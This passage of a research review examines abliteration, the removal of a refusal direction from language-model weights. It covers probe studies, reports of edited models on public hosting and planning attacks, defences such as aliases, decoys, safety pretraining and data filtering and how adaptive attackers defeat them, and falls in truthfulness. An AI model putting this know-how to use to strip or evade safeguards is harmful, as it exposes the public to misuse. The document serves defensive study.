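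They would also need to read the replies, because the classifier behind the table sometimes counts a clarifying question as a refusal. In one case, a user asked where to take a friend for dinner, the model asked what food the friend liked, and the classifier marked this as a refusal. Some of the replies still counted as refusals in the lower rows of the table may be ordinary ones like this, which editing the model would not be expected to remove.

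## Whether the edited model still recognises harmful requests

An edited model that writes a phishing email on request may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still do so but no longer refuse as a result. The email would look the same either way, so researchers need a way to measure whether the model recognises harm that doesn't depend on how it responds.

The difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues used can't serve as that measure, because instruction-tuned models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference mixes harmfulness with refusal.

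### Requests that break the pattern

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used models' mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. For each of three models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B), they collected harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to explain how to sever one's employment with a company, presumably because of the word "sever".

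Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark where the reply begins. The researchers recorded one activation at the last token of the request and another at the last token of the template. Both can carry information from the whole request, because attention lets each token draw on earlier ones. When the researchers left out the tokens after the request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96–100% to 59–85%, depending on the model. This suggested that part of the refusal forms only at those tokens.

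At each place, the researchers averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of answered harmless ones. They then scored each mistake by which average it resembled more:

score = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the end of the request, the scores for the model's mistakes mostly matched the content of the requests, with answered harmful requests above zero and refused harmless ones below it. At the end of the template, the scores mostly matched whether the model answered or refused, though in Llama 2 only in later layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looked for its shared core of features just before the reply, so those features may have more to do with the decision to refuse than with recognising harm.

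Zhao and colleagues measure a score at the end of the request, average it over layers, and call the result the model's "belief" that the request is harmful, although it is only a difference between two cosine similarities. The score is less reliable for single requests than on average. When they used its sign to detect harm, it flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, but many of the harmful requests that the two newer models answered were harmless by this measure. Some of those requests may have been mild enough that their harmfulness is debatable.

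### A question that reverses the answer

The clustering shows only that the information is there. To test what the two directions do, the researchers first added each one to the activations of harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions led to refusals, this test could not distinguish their roles, although the directions are far from identical (their cosine similarity is about 0.1 in Llama 2).

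The team therefore designed a task in which the more harmful a model judges a request to be, the less its answer should sound like a refusal. After each request, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. The right answer for a harmless request is "No". A direction that makes the request seem more harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model sound as if it is refusing should leave it at "No".

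Adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly". This last result fits a push towards more agreeable wording, but makes little sense as a judgement about harm.

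The comparison was not quite even. The team added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all the tokens because it had almost no effect when added only before the question. That included the tokens just before the answer, where it could push the model directly towards "No". The experiment is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement.

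The harmfulness direction also seems to vary more by topic than the refusal direction does. On requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting a harmfulness direction derived from the same category at the most effective layer made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. The rate was 32% with a direction derived from political campaigning and 52% with the average over all categories. A probe for one kind of harm may therefore miss another.

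When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the steering test, adding a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter run on Llama that included random directions of the same size for comparison, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore better for Qwen than for Llama.

### From steering to removal

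Zhao and colleagues studied jailbreaks and fine-tuning, which make models answer harmful requests as abliteration does, but they did not remove the refusal direction from any model. Adversarial suffixes and some role-playing prompts lowered the refusal score, but the harmfulness score often stayed positive. Persuasive rewordings sometimes made the request itself look harmless.

The team also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to answer other harmful requests, but the harmfulness score of those requests barely changed. The fine-tuned models behaved like abliterated ones, but they still had a direction that caused refusals when the researchers added it, so fine-tuning had left in place much of what abliteration is meant to remove.

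The claim that an edited model still recognises harm is an inference rather than a finding of the paper. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The inference is plausible if harmfulness and refusal have different directions, but a projection that equalises the average activations for harmful and harmless requests might erase more than refusal.

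### What a projection can erase

*LEACE* (2023), by Belrose and colleagues, shows that a concept is erased for linear classifiers exactly when the two classes have the same average activation. Erased means that no linear classifier can predict the class with a lower average loss than a constant guess, which ignores the activation. The result holds for any convex loss, the kind normally used to train such classifiers.

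The proof of the first half is short. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b from an activation x. If m is the average activation of both classes, then both have the average score w·m + b. For a convex penalty L, the average penalty over a class is never lower than the penalty at its average score:

average of L(w·x + b) ≥ L(w·m + b)

The right-hand side is the penalty for giving every request the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the classifier.

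Projecting out a difference of averages meets this condition. If the harmful average is m₁ and the harmless average is m₀, the difference m₁ − m₀ lies entirely along r. Projection removes everything along r, so the averages become equal. The result covers only linear classifiers, and only the layer, position and requests used to compute the averages, so other probes might still find harm in an edited model.

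Suppose activations have three numbers. At one layer, two harmful requests have the activations (4, 2, 0) and (4, −2, 0), and two harmless ones have (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The averages are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so r is (1, 0, 0). After projection, the activations are

- harmful: (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0)
- harmless: (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0)

Both averages are now (0, 0, 0). But squaring the second number gives 4 for the harmful requests and 1 for the harmless ones, so a non-linear probe can still separate them perfectly.

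The model itself can also separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because its MLPs are non-linear. Suppose a later layer writes the absolute value of the second number into the third. The harmful requests become (0, 2, 2) and (0, −2, 2), and the harmless ones become (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1). A linear probe at that layer can then tell them apart by checking whether the third number is above 1.5. Projecting out r again would change nothing, since none of these activations has a component along r.

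The difference between the harmful and harmless averages can also return with different requests. Two new harmful requests at (4, 3, 0) and (4, 1, 0) would become (0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their second number averages 2, while the harmless average is 0, so a linear classifier would again beat a constant guess. The difference can also return at other positions in the text, where harmful and harmless requests may differ along other directions.

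An edit that acts throughout a model complicates matters further, because changing one layer changes what every later layer receives. To erase part-of-speech information from whole models, *LEACE* had to compute a new transformation for each layer after applying the earlier ones. Removing a single refusal direction does not guarantee erasure at every layer. *LEACE* also conjectures that, in general, it is infeasible to hide a concept from every non-linear probe without damaging the rest of the activation.

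Even the linear result is limited. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank harmful requests above harmless ones when the two groups have the same average. If three harmful requests score 1 and a fourth scores −3, their average is 0, the same as for four harmless requests that all score 0. But the harmful request scores higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs.

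### Harm probes in edited models

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested edited models directly by comparing base, instruction-tuned and abliterated versions of four small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The abliterated versions came ready-made from Hugging Face. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

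For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then tested it on other requests, more than a third of which came from benchmarks not used for fitting. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the edited models were within 0.003 of their originals. Base models scored nearly as high, so the signal doesn't depend on refusal training. Llorente-Saguer's earlier paper, *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026), found differences of 0.002 and 0.005 between two edited models and their originals.

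A probe could reach such figures by detecting surface features of the requests rather than harmfulness. In the raw data, nearly all the harmful requests used for fitting ended in a full stop and nearly all the harmless ones did not, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. The test also included harmless requests with alarming words, which the probe still ranked below harmful ones at least 97% of the time on average, so it is unlikely to have detected only violent vocabulary.

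A probe's AUROC can stay close to 1 despite a loss that matters in practice. A filter must raise few false alarms, so the paper also reports how many harmful requests a probe catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. The next table gives this measure for a simpler probe, the plain difference of averages, at a layer chosen for each family's base model. The values are calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

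| Family | AUROC, original | AUROC, edited | Caught, original | Caught, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 64% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 82% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 83% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 75% | 71% |

The edited model did worse in the "caught" columns in every family, even where the AUROC hardly moved. Some of this may be noise, since 1% of the 750 harmless test requests is only seven or eight. Probing another layer might also have given a different result. Still, the results suggest that abliteration makes harmful requests somewhat harder to detect, at least for a simple probe.

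In the main test, Llorente-Saguer left out the chat template and took the highest value of each number in the activation across the request's tokens, which is a non-linear step. The results therefore concern the request itself, not the position where the model starts its reply.

In another experiment on the four instruction-tuned models, the harm direction read across the request's tokens was about 73° from the one read at the end of the template, which Arditi and colleagues would have called the refusal direction. Projecting out the end-of-template direction and fitting a new probe lowered the AUROC at the end of the template by 0.19 to 0.40. In Llama 3.2 1B, it fell from 0.999 to 0.601. Across the request's tokens, it changed by no more than 0.02. The theory of concept erasure would predict roughly this pattern. It allows the scores at the end of the template to stay above 0.5, as they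 did, because the test requests differed from those used for fitting and because AUROC measures ranking.

The experiment used activations recorded from unedited models, so it doesn't show what reaches the end of the template in an edited model while it runs. The study has a single author and covers short English requests without jailbreaks. Only the Qwen3.5 models had more than 1.3 billion parameters, with up to 9 billion, and their AUROC remained at 0.98 to 0.99.

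### What "the model still knows" could mean

The claim that an edited model still "knows" a request is harmful might mean that a probe can detect the harm from the model's activations, that the model uses this information when it generates a reply, or that it would classify the request as harmful if asked. The probe results support only the first of these, and that support is now good for small models and plainly worded requests.

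It is harder to establish whether the edited model uses its information about harm, because a probe can't show this. The most relevant evidence comes from moral judgement, a related ability. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, a probe still identified moral content perfectly, and the model's score for judging moral scenarios fell only from 75% to 73%. Evidently the model could still use moral information to make these judgements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 75% to about 60%, while removing random directions hardly changed it. That loss is too specific to be explained by general damage, and it suggests that Llama's refusals and moral judgements rely on some of the same mechanisms.

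Neither result shows whether a request's harmfulness still affects how an edited model answers it. It might, for instance, lead the model to add a warning or leave out the most dangerous details. Researchers could test this by subtracting the harmfulness direction in an edited model and checking whether the warnings disappear.

What an edited model says when asked about harm is the easiest of these to test, but its answers are easy to misread. Zhao and colleagues asked about harm only in models whose refusal direction was intact, and found that pushing against this direction could turn "No" into "Certainly" without any plausible change in judgement. Abliteration might shift an edited model's answers in the same way. A fair test would therefore word half the questions so that "No" means harmful. Even a correct answer would leave open whether the model considers harm when nobody asks, because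 the question itself may prompt it to assess harm it would otherwise ignore.

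## Attempts to make refusal harder to remove

According to an NPR story carried by WXXI News in May 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. These figures are only a rough guide to use because they count uploads, and one original model can have many edited versions. Automated tools also let people with no background in machine learning use the technique.

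Some people can now use an edited model without running it themselves. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto. Its newest model is a version of GLM-5.3 with many of the safeguards removed; the original is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can query the company's models through a web browser or a programming interface, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

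The company mainly argues that testers who attack a system with its owner's permission need to reproduce what criminals would do, and that ordinary models often refuse to help. SC Media reports that some security firms find edited models useful for this, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones. Other defenders object to refusal training itself. Users complain that the big chatbots refuse harmless requests, and the developer of one abliteration tool told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He also fears that only the powerful will have unrestricted models.

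Critics expect people to use the models for harm. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, worries most about models encouraging violence. He told NPR that some edited models respond cheerfully and enthusiastically to violent plans, which might push an isolated person further. The evidence of misuse is still anecdotal. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a cybercrime forum user recommended an abliteration tool to another who wanted help with scam calls.

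The operator of a hosted service can still control how people use it. One such service, Abliteration, offers its customers a moderation layer, but SC Media reports that it had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

### What lawmakers have proposed

Members of the US House of Representatives saw edited models at a closed-door briefing in the spring of 2026. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, which relays a Politico story, reports that researchers asked an original and an edited model to plan an attack on a public event, and that the original refused while the edited one gave detailed steps. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, said a model took less than three seconds to answer his question about kidnapping a member of Congress. The demonstration showed that edited models comply with such requests, but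 it did not establish whether their plans would work.

Two proposals in Congress cover AI models in general. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

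A shutdown order could stop a hosted service but not the copies on people's own machines. For open-weight models, the power to block a release would matter more, as long as reviewers consider what the model would do after someone edits it.

Developers can try to make refusal harder to remove before they publish a model's weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer open models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly more resistant.

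### Training on longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues tried to make refusal harder to locate inside a model by training models to give longer, less formulaic refusals. Each refusal has a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. For example, a model asked how to fake an email address for a phishing attack first describes what email spoofing is, then declines to help and explains the harm spoofing causes.

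The researchers used GPT-4o to write such refusals for 4,289 harmful requests. They added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the models would not learn to refuse everything. They fine-tuned three small models on the combined set, then looked for a refusal direction in each and removed it. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each version refused.

| Model | Original | Original, edited | Retrained | Retrained, edited |
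|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Retraining did little harm to the models' general ability. MMLU scores fell by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Their refusals also became longer.

Abliteration did more damage to the retrained models than to the originals. The retrained Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, while the original's fell by less than a point. In the smallest Qwen model, perplexity almost doubled, from 26.7 to 49.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 49.5 is equivalent to choosing among about 50 equally likely tokens. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the rest of the model, so removing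 it also removes something useful.

Some of the remaining refusals may be nonsense, because the judge, another language model, sorted replies into safe and unsafe. Only 89.1% of the replies from the edited, retrained Llama were coherent. Even if every incoherent reply had counted as a refusal, about 82% of the questions would still have received a coherent refusal, four times the rate for the edited original model.

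### What it means to spread a signal

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute their result to longer refusals spreading the signal over many dimensions, but spreading alone would not protect a model. Suppose refusal depends on the total strength of a signal along four perpendicular directions, and every harmful request has the signal (½, ½, ½, ½). The difference of averages points in exactly that direction, so projection removes the whole signal even though it was spread over four dimensions.

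Now suppose that each request uses only one of the four directions, and that equal numbers of requests use each. The average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so r is again (½, ½, ½, ½). A request with the signal (1, 0, 0, 0) has a reading of ½ along r, and projection leaves

(1, 0, 0, 0) − ½ × (½, ½, ½, ½) = (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼)

The remaining signal is √0.75, or about 87%, of its original length. With n directions instead of four, the remaining share is √(1 − 1/n). Spreading therefore helps when the mixture of directions varies between requests or within a reply.

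Longer refusals might produce the second kind of variation. A standard refusal begins with "I cannot", so the model has to choose refusal by the first word. A longer refusal begins with an overview, as a helpful answer might, so the model can make that choice some sentences later. This would fit how Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *INSEP*, as dispersing refusal across token positions.

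Abu Shairah and colleagues argue that their retrained models keep refusing after abliteration because their activations for harmful and harmless requests stay well separated. Abliteration reduced the distance between the average final activations for the two kinds of request by 26 to 38% in the original models, but only 10 to 18% in the retrained ones. In Llama, however, the distance fell from 112 to 83 in the original model and from 75 to 61 in the retrained model, and the retrained model was the one that still refused. Distances in two differently trained models may not be comparable, but the separation alone doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

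The researchers tested the defence on three models of at most 7 billion parameters, against one kind of attack. They did not test whether further fine-tuning would undo it, and they acknowledge that cleverly worded prompts might still get past it. Brugere and colleagues left this defence out of their comparison of seven defences, so their results don't provide an independent check.

### Hiding the signal

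*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a defense that aims to disrupt the search for the refusal direction and requires no further training. Some parts of a model write the refusal signal into the residual stream, and later parts read it. Truong changes the weights so that the parts that write the signal write a small random vector, the alias, instead. Truong also adjusts the parts that read it so that their outputs stay close to what they were.

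For example, suppose one layer adds 6 units along r for a harmful request, and a later layer makes the model refuse if the reading along r is above 3. After the change, the first layer adds 0.1 units along a random direction a, and the later layer makes the model refuse if 60 times the reading along a is above 3. The result is still 6, so the model refuses as before. But comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests no longer shows a large difference along r, and may mostly show other differences between the two sets, such as vocabulary.

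The developer has to make the change before it releases the model, because anyone with the unprotected weights can ignore the protected ones. Truong tested two models with one standard form of abliteration. In the next table, a higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse. The scores are not percentages and can be negative. The last two columns give accuracy on arithmetic problems and exam questions before abliteration.

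| Model | Refusal score | Score after abliteration | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0 | 5.7 | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B with aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.1 | −16.0 | 56.2% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B with aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 | 33.6% | 69.3% |

Aliases roughly halved the fall in Llama's score, with few side effects. In Gemma they prevented more of the fall, but the score still became negative, and the model lost two fifths of its arithmetic accuracy. Truong attributes this to a broader change to Gemma's weights, which disturbed more of the residual stream. Most activations only partly match the replaced signal, so the substitution also adds noise when the model processes unrelated text.

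It is hard to tell from these scores how many harmful requests an edited model would answer. The paper also gives rates of harmful output, but those were evidently measured before abliteration, since the rate for unprotected Llama is only 2%.

Brugere and colleagues tested aliases more widely and got much worse results. They used the method's default settings and measured how harmful, coherent and direct the model's replies were. On Qwen2.5 7B, aliases reduced the average harm score after abliteration from 0.80 to 0.04. But only about half of the protected model's replies were coherent, and only about half answered the question. When a user asked how to make a replica document for a prank, for example, the model replied with a garbled document heading.

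To rank the defences, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

score = (1 − average harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of MMLU accuracy kept)

For aliases on Qwen, the average harm over five attacks was 0.063, the lowest of the three quality measures was 0.527, and the model kept 85% of its MMLU accuracy. Subtracting the harm from one and multiplying by the other two figures gives about 0.42, which is below the undefended model's 0.47.

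This comparison may be somewhat unfair to aliases. Truong searched for settings that suited each model, whereas Brugere and colleagues used the default settings on models for which nobody had tuned them, and the results varied a great deal between runs. Brugere and colleagues also designed the ranking for a paper in which their own defence comes first. Still, a ranking by harm score alone would have put a badly damaged model near the top, and many earlier papers report little besides that score.

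### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Truong concedes that aliases make the refusal signal harder to find but not stronger. The model still refuses, so the signal must reach the later layers in some form, and a different kind of search might find it.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, add a decoy signal to the model. When the model receives a harmful request, it produces a large extra signal at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests mostly finds this decoy, and removing it leaves the real refusal signal largely intact. On Llama 3 8B, the decoy reduced the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 2%, but the rate rose to 65% against an attacker who kept adapting to the defence. Three earlier defences, which had retrained the model, did no better as a group,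 with rates of 58 to 75%.

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that training spreads refusal more widely through a model's parameters than directly changing the weights does. They cite a different, automated attack that succeeded 18% of the time against their decoys and 1% of the time against one of the trained defences. But it succeeded more than 80% of the time against two others, so training alone can't explain the difference.

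Brugere and colleagues propose a defence that retrains the model until its activations on harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that abliteration would remove. It also trains the model to keep its original refusals, which must then depend on other differences between the activations. After standard abliteration, the protected Qwen2.5 7B had an average harm score of 0.05, and nearly all its replies remained coherent. The researchers did not test an attacker who searches the protected model for a new, most effective direction, and they say that their method makes an attack harder but doesn't rule one out.

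### Teaching safety during pre-training

Safety pretraining changes the text from which a model first learns, whereas the defences described so far start from a finished model. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2, which other researchers had trained on differently prepared data.

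Agnihotri and colleagues compared six versions of a model, each trained on different data, with four ordinary open-weight models. The first version learned from an unfiltered mixture of text, and the second only from text that a classifier had rated safe. For the third, the developers added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. Two more versions built on the third, one with tags that mark harmful material and the other with examples of refusals. The last version combined all these measures. The researchers also made an edited copy of each of the ten models, for a total of 20, by removing the refusal direction while the model ran instead of changing its weights.

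Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. ChatGPT with GPT-5 classified the replies as refusals or not, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people who labelled 200 of the replies. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 were much less accurate, classifying nearly all replies to harmful requests as refusals, including some that plainly answered the request.

The version with all the measures refused most harmful requests both before and after the edit. The versions with tags or refusals alongside the rewritten text also kept their refusals fairly well. The version with rewritten text alone refused the most harmful requests at first but lost many of those refusals after the edit, so a model's refusal rate before an edit is a poor guide to its rate afterwards.

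Agnihotri and colleagues propose that the combined training spreads safety cues across the model, whereas refusal training alone concentrates them along one direction. This remains a hypothesis because they counted refusals but did not measure representations. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, but none of the safety-pretrained versions used refusals as its only safety measure. The nearest comparison is the standard SmolLM2, which also differs from those versions in other ways.

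Qwen3 14B lost no refusals in this test, which could mean that it is robust or that the edit didn't work on it. When Muhamed and colleagues applied standard abliteration to the smaller Qwen3 8B, it complied with about 91% of harmful requests. If the edit failed on Qwen3 14B, it may also have been weak on some of the safety-pretrained models, and their refusals would then be weaker evidence that they resist abliteration.

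With only 50 harmful requests per system, moderate differences are also uncertain. If a model refuses 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The study didn't test general ability, so any loss of ability from the extra safety is unknown. The models rarely refused harmless requests before or after the edit, which is evidence that the safer versions don't simply refuse everything.

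### Leaving the knowledge out

The version trained only on safe text refused fewer harmful requests after the edit, but its answers were not necessarily dangerous. A model that has never read how to make a toxin may agree to explain it and then write something useless, which would still count as a failure of the defence if only refusals were measured.

Longer refusals, aliases and decoys all leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, so they protect it only until someone stops the model from refusing. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning that knowledge. Abliteration could then remove every refusal without exposing it, because projection can't supply facts that the model never learned.

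In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models given safeguards after pre-training, and their unrelated abilities did not measurably suffer. Fine-tuning is a harder test than abliteration in one respect, because it can teach a model something new.

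The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for instance from a search tool, so a capable model with access to the right documents may not need to have memorized them. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it can't protect a model that is already public, and developers must decide in advance which knowledge is too dangerous to include. Much of biology is useful for both medicine and weapons, so a filter that is too broad would make the model worse at legitimate work.

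The method suits risks that depend on specialized knowledge. A threatening letter or a script for a scam call takes little more than fluent writing and some understanding of people, and no developer could filter those abilities out of a general-purpose model.

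## Truthfulness and judgement after abliteration

Abliteration can change a model's answers to questions that the original would not have refused. Edited models score slightly lower than their originals on a test of popular misconceptions, and in one experiment they were more optimistic about share prices. This matters to people who use an edited model for ordinary work and expect it to differ only in what it refuses.

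### A repeated fall on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions whose popular answers are false. One is what happens if you swallow chewing gum, and the popular answer is that it takes seven years to digest. In the common multiple-choice version, the score is the probability a model gives to the true answers as a share of the probability it gives to all the listed answers.

The table shows scores before and after abliteration, in per cent, with the largest fall first. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) measured Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in *Behind Harmful Compliance*. The other figures come from Arditi and colleagues and cover the largest model in each model family they tested.

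| Model | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 50.8 | −4.2 |
| Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9 | 60.2 | −2.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 |

*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026), which is mainly about another way of removing refusals, describes TruthfulQA scores as comparable to the unedited model's. "Comparable" might also cover a fall of two points.

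No single row is strong evidence. With 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 3.4 percentage points, although the error on the difference is smaller because both versions answered the same questions. The fall in all seven scores is more convincing. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all seven falling would be 1 in 128. The true chance is higher because the models are related and were tested on the same questions, but it is hard to attribute the whole pattern to luck.

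Arditi and colleagues suggest that the test comes close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. They also point to earlier research in which scores fell after fine-tuning removed a model's refusals.

Kabir and Tiganj's comparison supports a link between truthfulness and refusal, because two quite different ways of removing refusals lowered truthfulness by about the same amount. Besides abliterating Qwen2.5 7B, they made it comply with harmful requests through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. This lowered its TruthfulQA score by 2.9 points, almost exactly as much as abliteration did, while its scores on all five tests of core ability rose. However, they ran each method only once per model.

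### Truth that a probe can still read

An edited model might score lower because it has lost information about what is true, or because it still has the information but tends to give the popular answer. A post submitted to an online AI safety forum in July 2026 describes an attempt to distinguish these possibilities. The forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written or edited by a language model, which concerns the writing rather than the results. The results are worth following up but tentative, because nobody has replicated them and the author edited each model only once.

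In a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, abliteration hardly changed the accuracy of linear probes trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations, which was 87.3% before and 86.7% after. In a separate test, the model preferred the true answer to the false one on 49.9% of questions before abliteration and 46.3% after.

These figures come from a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer to each question. In the older multiple-choice version, several false answers often resemble one another, so someone who picks the odd one out can score well without reading the question.

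The edited model might also have preferred false answers because they are smoother and more familiar, whatever their truth. To check this, the author calculated a truth margin for each question:

truth margin = average log-probability per token of the true answer − the same average for the false answer

If the averages are −1.0 for the true answer and −1.3 for the false one, the margin is 0.3. Abliteration lowered Qwen's average margin by 0.113. Adjusting for the answers' length, fluency and word frequency gave a fall of 0.120, so a shift toward smoother text does not explain it.

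The effect was larger when models wrote their own answers. The author registered the plan for this experiment in advance and asked the original and edited versions of three models 790 questions. An answer counted as false only if two language models, acting as judges, both found a false claim in it.

| Model | Change in truth margin | False answers, original | False answers, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
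| Qwen 27B | −0.113 | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.082 | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.015 | 31.5% | 30.8% |

Qwen's answers changed from truthful to false on 115 questions and from false to truthful on only 20. Many of the new falsehoods were invented details in otherwise correct answers. For example, the original Qwen answered that the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" has no recorded composer, while the edited version named one without hedging.

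Gemma served as a control, because the edit had hardly changed its preferences between fixed answers. A rise in its false answers would have suggested that the two measurements were unrelated. But the edit's apparently small effect on Gemma may depend on the scoring. According to the same post, Wollschläger and colleagues found that a Gemma model's score fell by 8.3 points on the older multiple-choice version.

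The judges are another weakness. They came from the same family of models, and their agreement with human labels was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages in the table are uncertain. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the judges did not know which version wrote each answer and probably made similar mistakes on both.

The author concludes that the edited Qwen still knows the truth but has become more likely to state the popular falsehood. The probe shows only that the information is still readable. Suppose true statements have a reading of 2 along a truth direction and false ones −2, and the edit halves both. A probe trained on the edited model can still separate 1 from −1 perfectly. But if a later layer favours the true answer only when the reading is above 1.5, the edited model will give the popular one. The edit would then have weakened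 the model's internal signal for truth without lowering the probe's accuracy. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the strength of the signal in the original and edited models, or use the original model's probe on both.

### What a low KL divergence can miss

The edited Qwen had passed the usual check for side effects, with an average KL divergence from the original of 0.034 on ordinary prompts. That is not much more than the 0.026 produced by lowering the probability that a reply begins with "Sure" from 80% to 70%. The prompts did not include TruthfulQA questions, so a change confined to such questions could not affect the figure.

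Including them might not have helped much. Suppose the original model gives the true answer a probability of 55% and the false one 45%, and the edit reverses the two. The model now prefers the false answer, but the KL divergence is only

0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.45) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.55) ≈ 0.02

If the probability a model gives a correct answer falls from 99% to 95%, the KL divergence is about 0.025, although the model still favors the same answer. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities move, and a small move can reverse a close decision. Many TruthfulQA questions are close decisions, since the original Qwen chose the true answer only half the time. The post's author makes this argument but did not measure the divergence on the test questions, which would be easy to do.

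Longer answers contain more of these decisions. A model that writes three sentences about a nursery rhyme chooses dozens of words, and one changed name can make the answer false. This may be why the effect on Qwen was about 12 points when it wrote free text and less than 4 points when it chose between two fixed answers.

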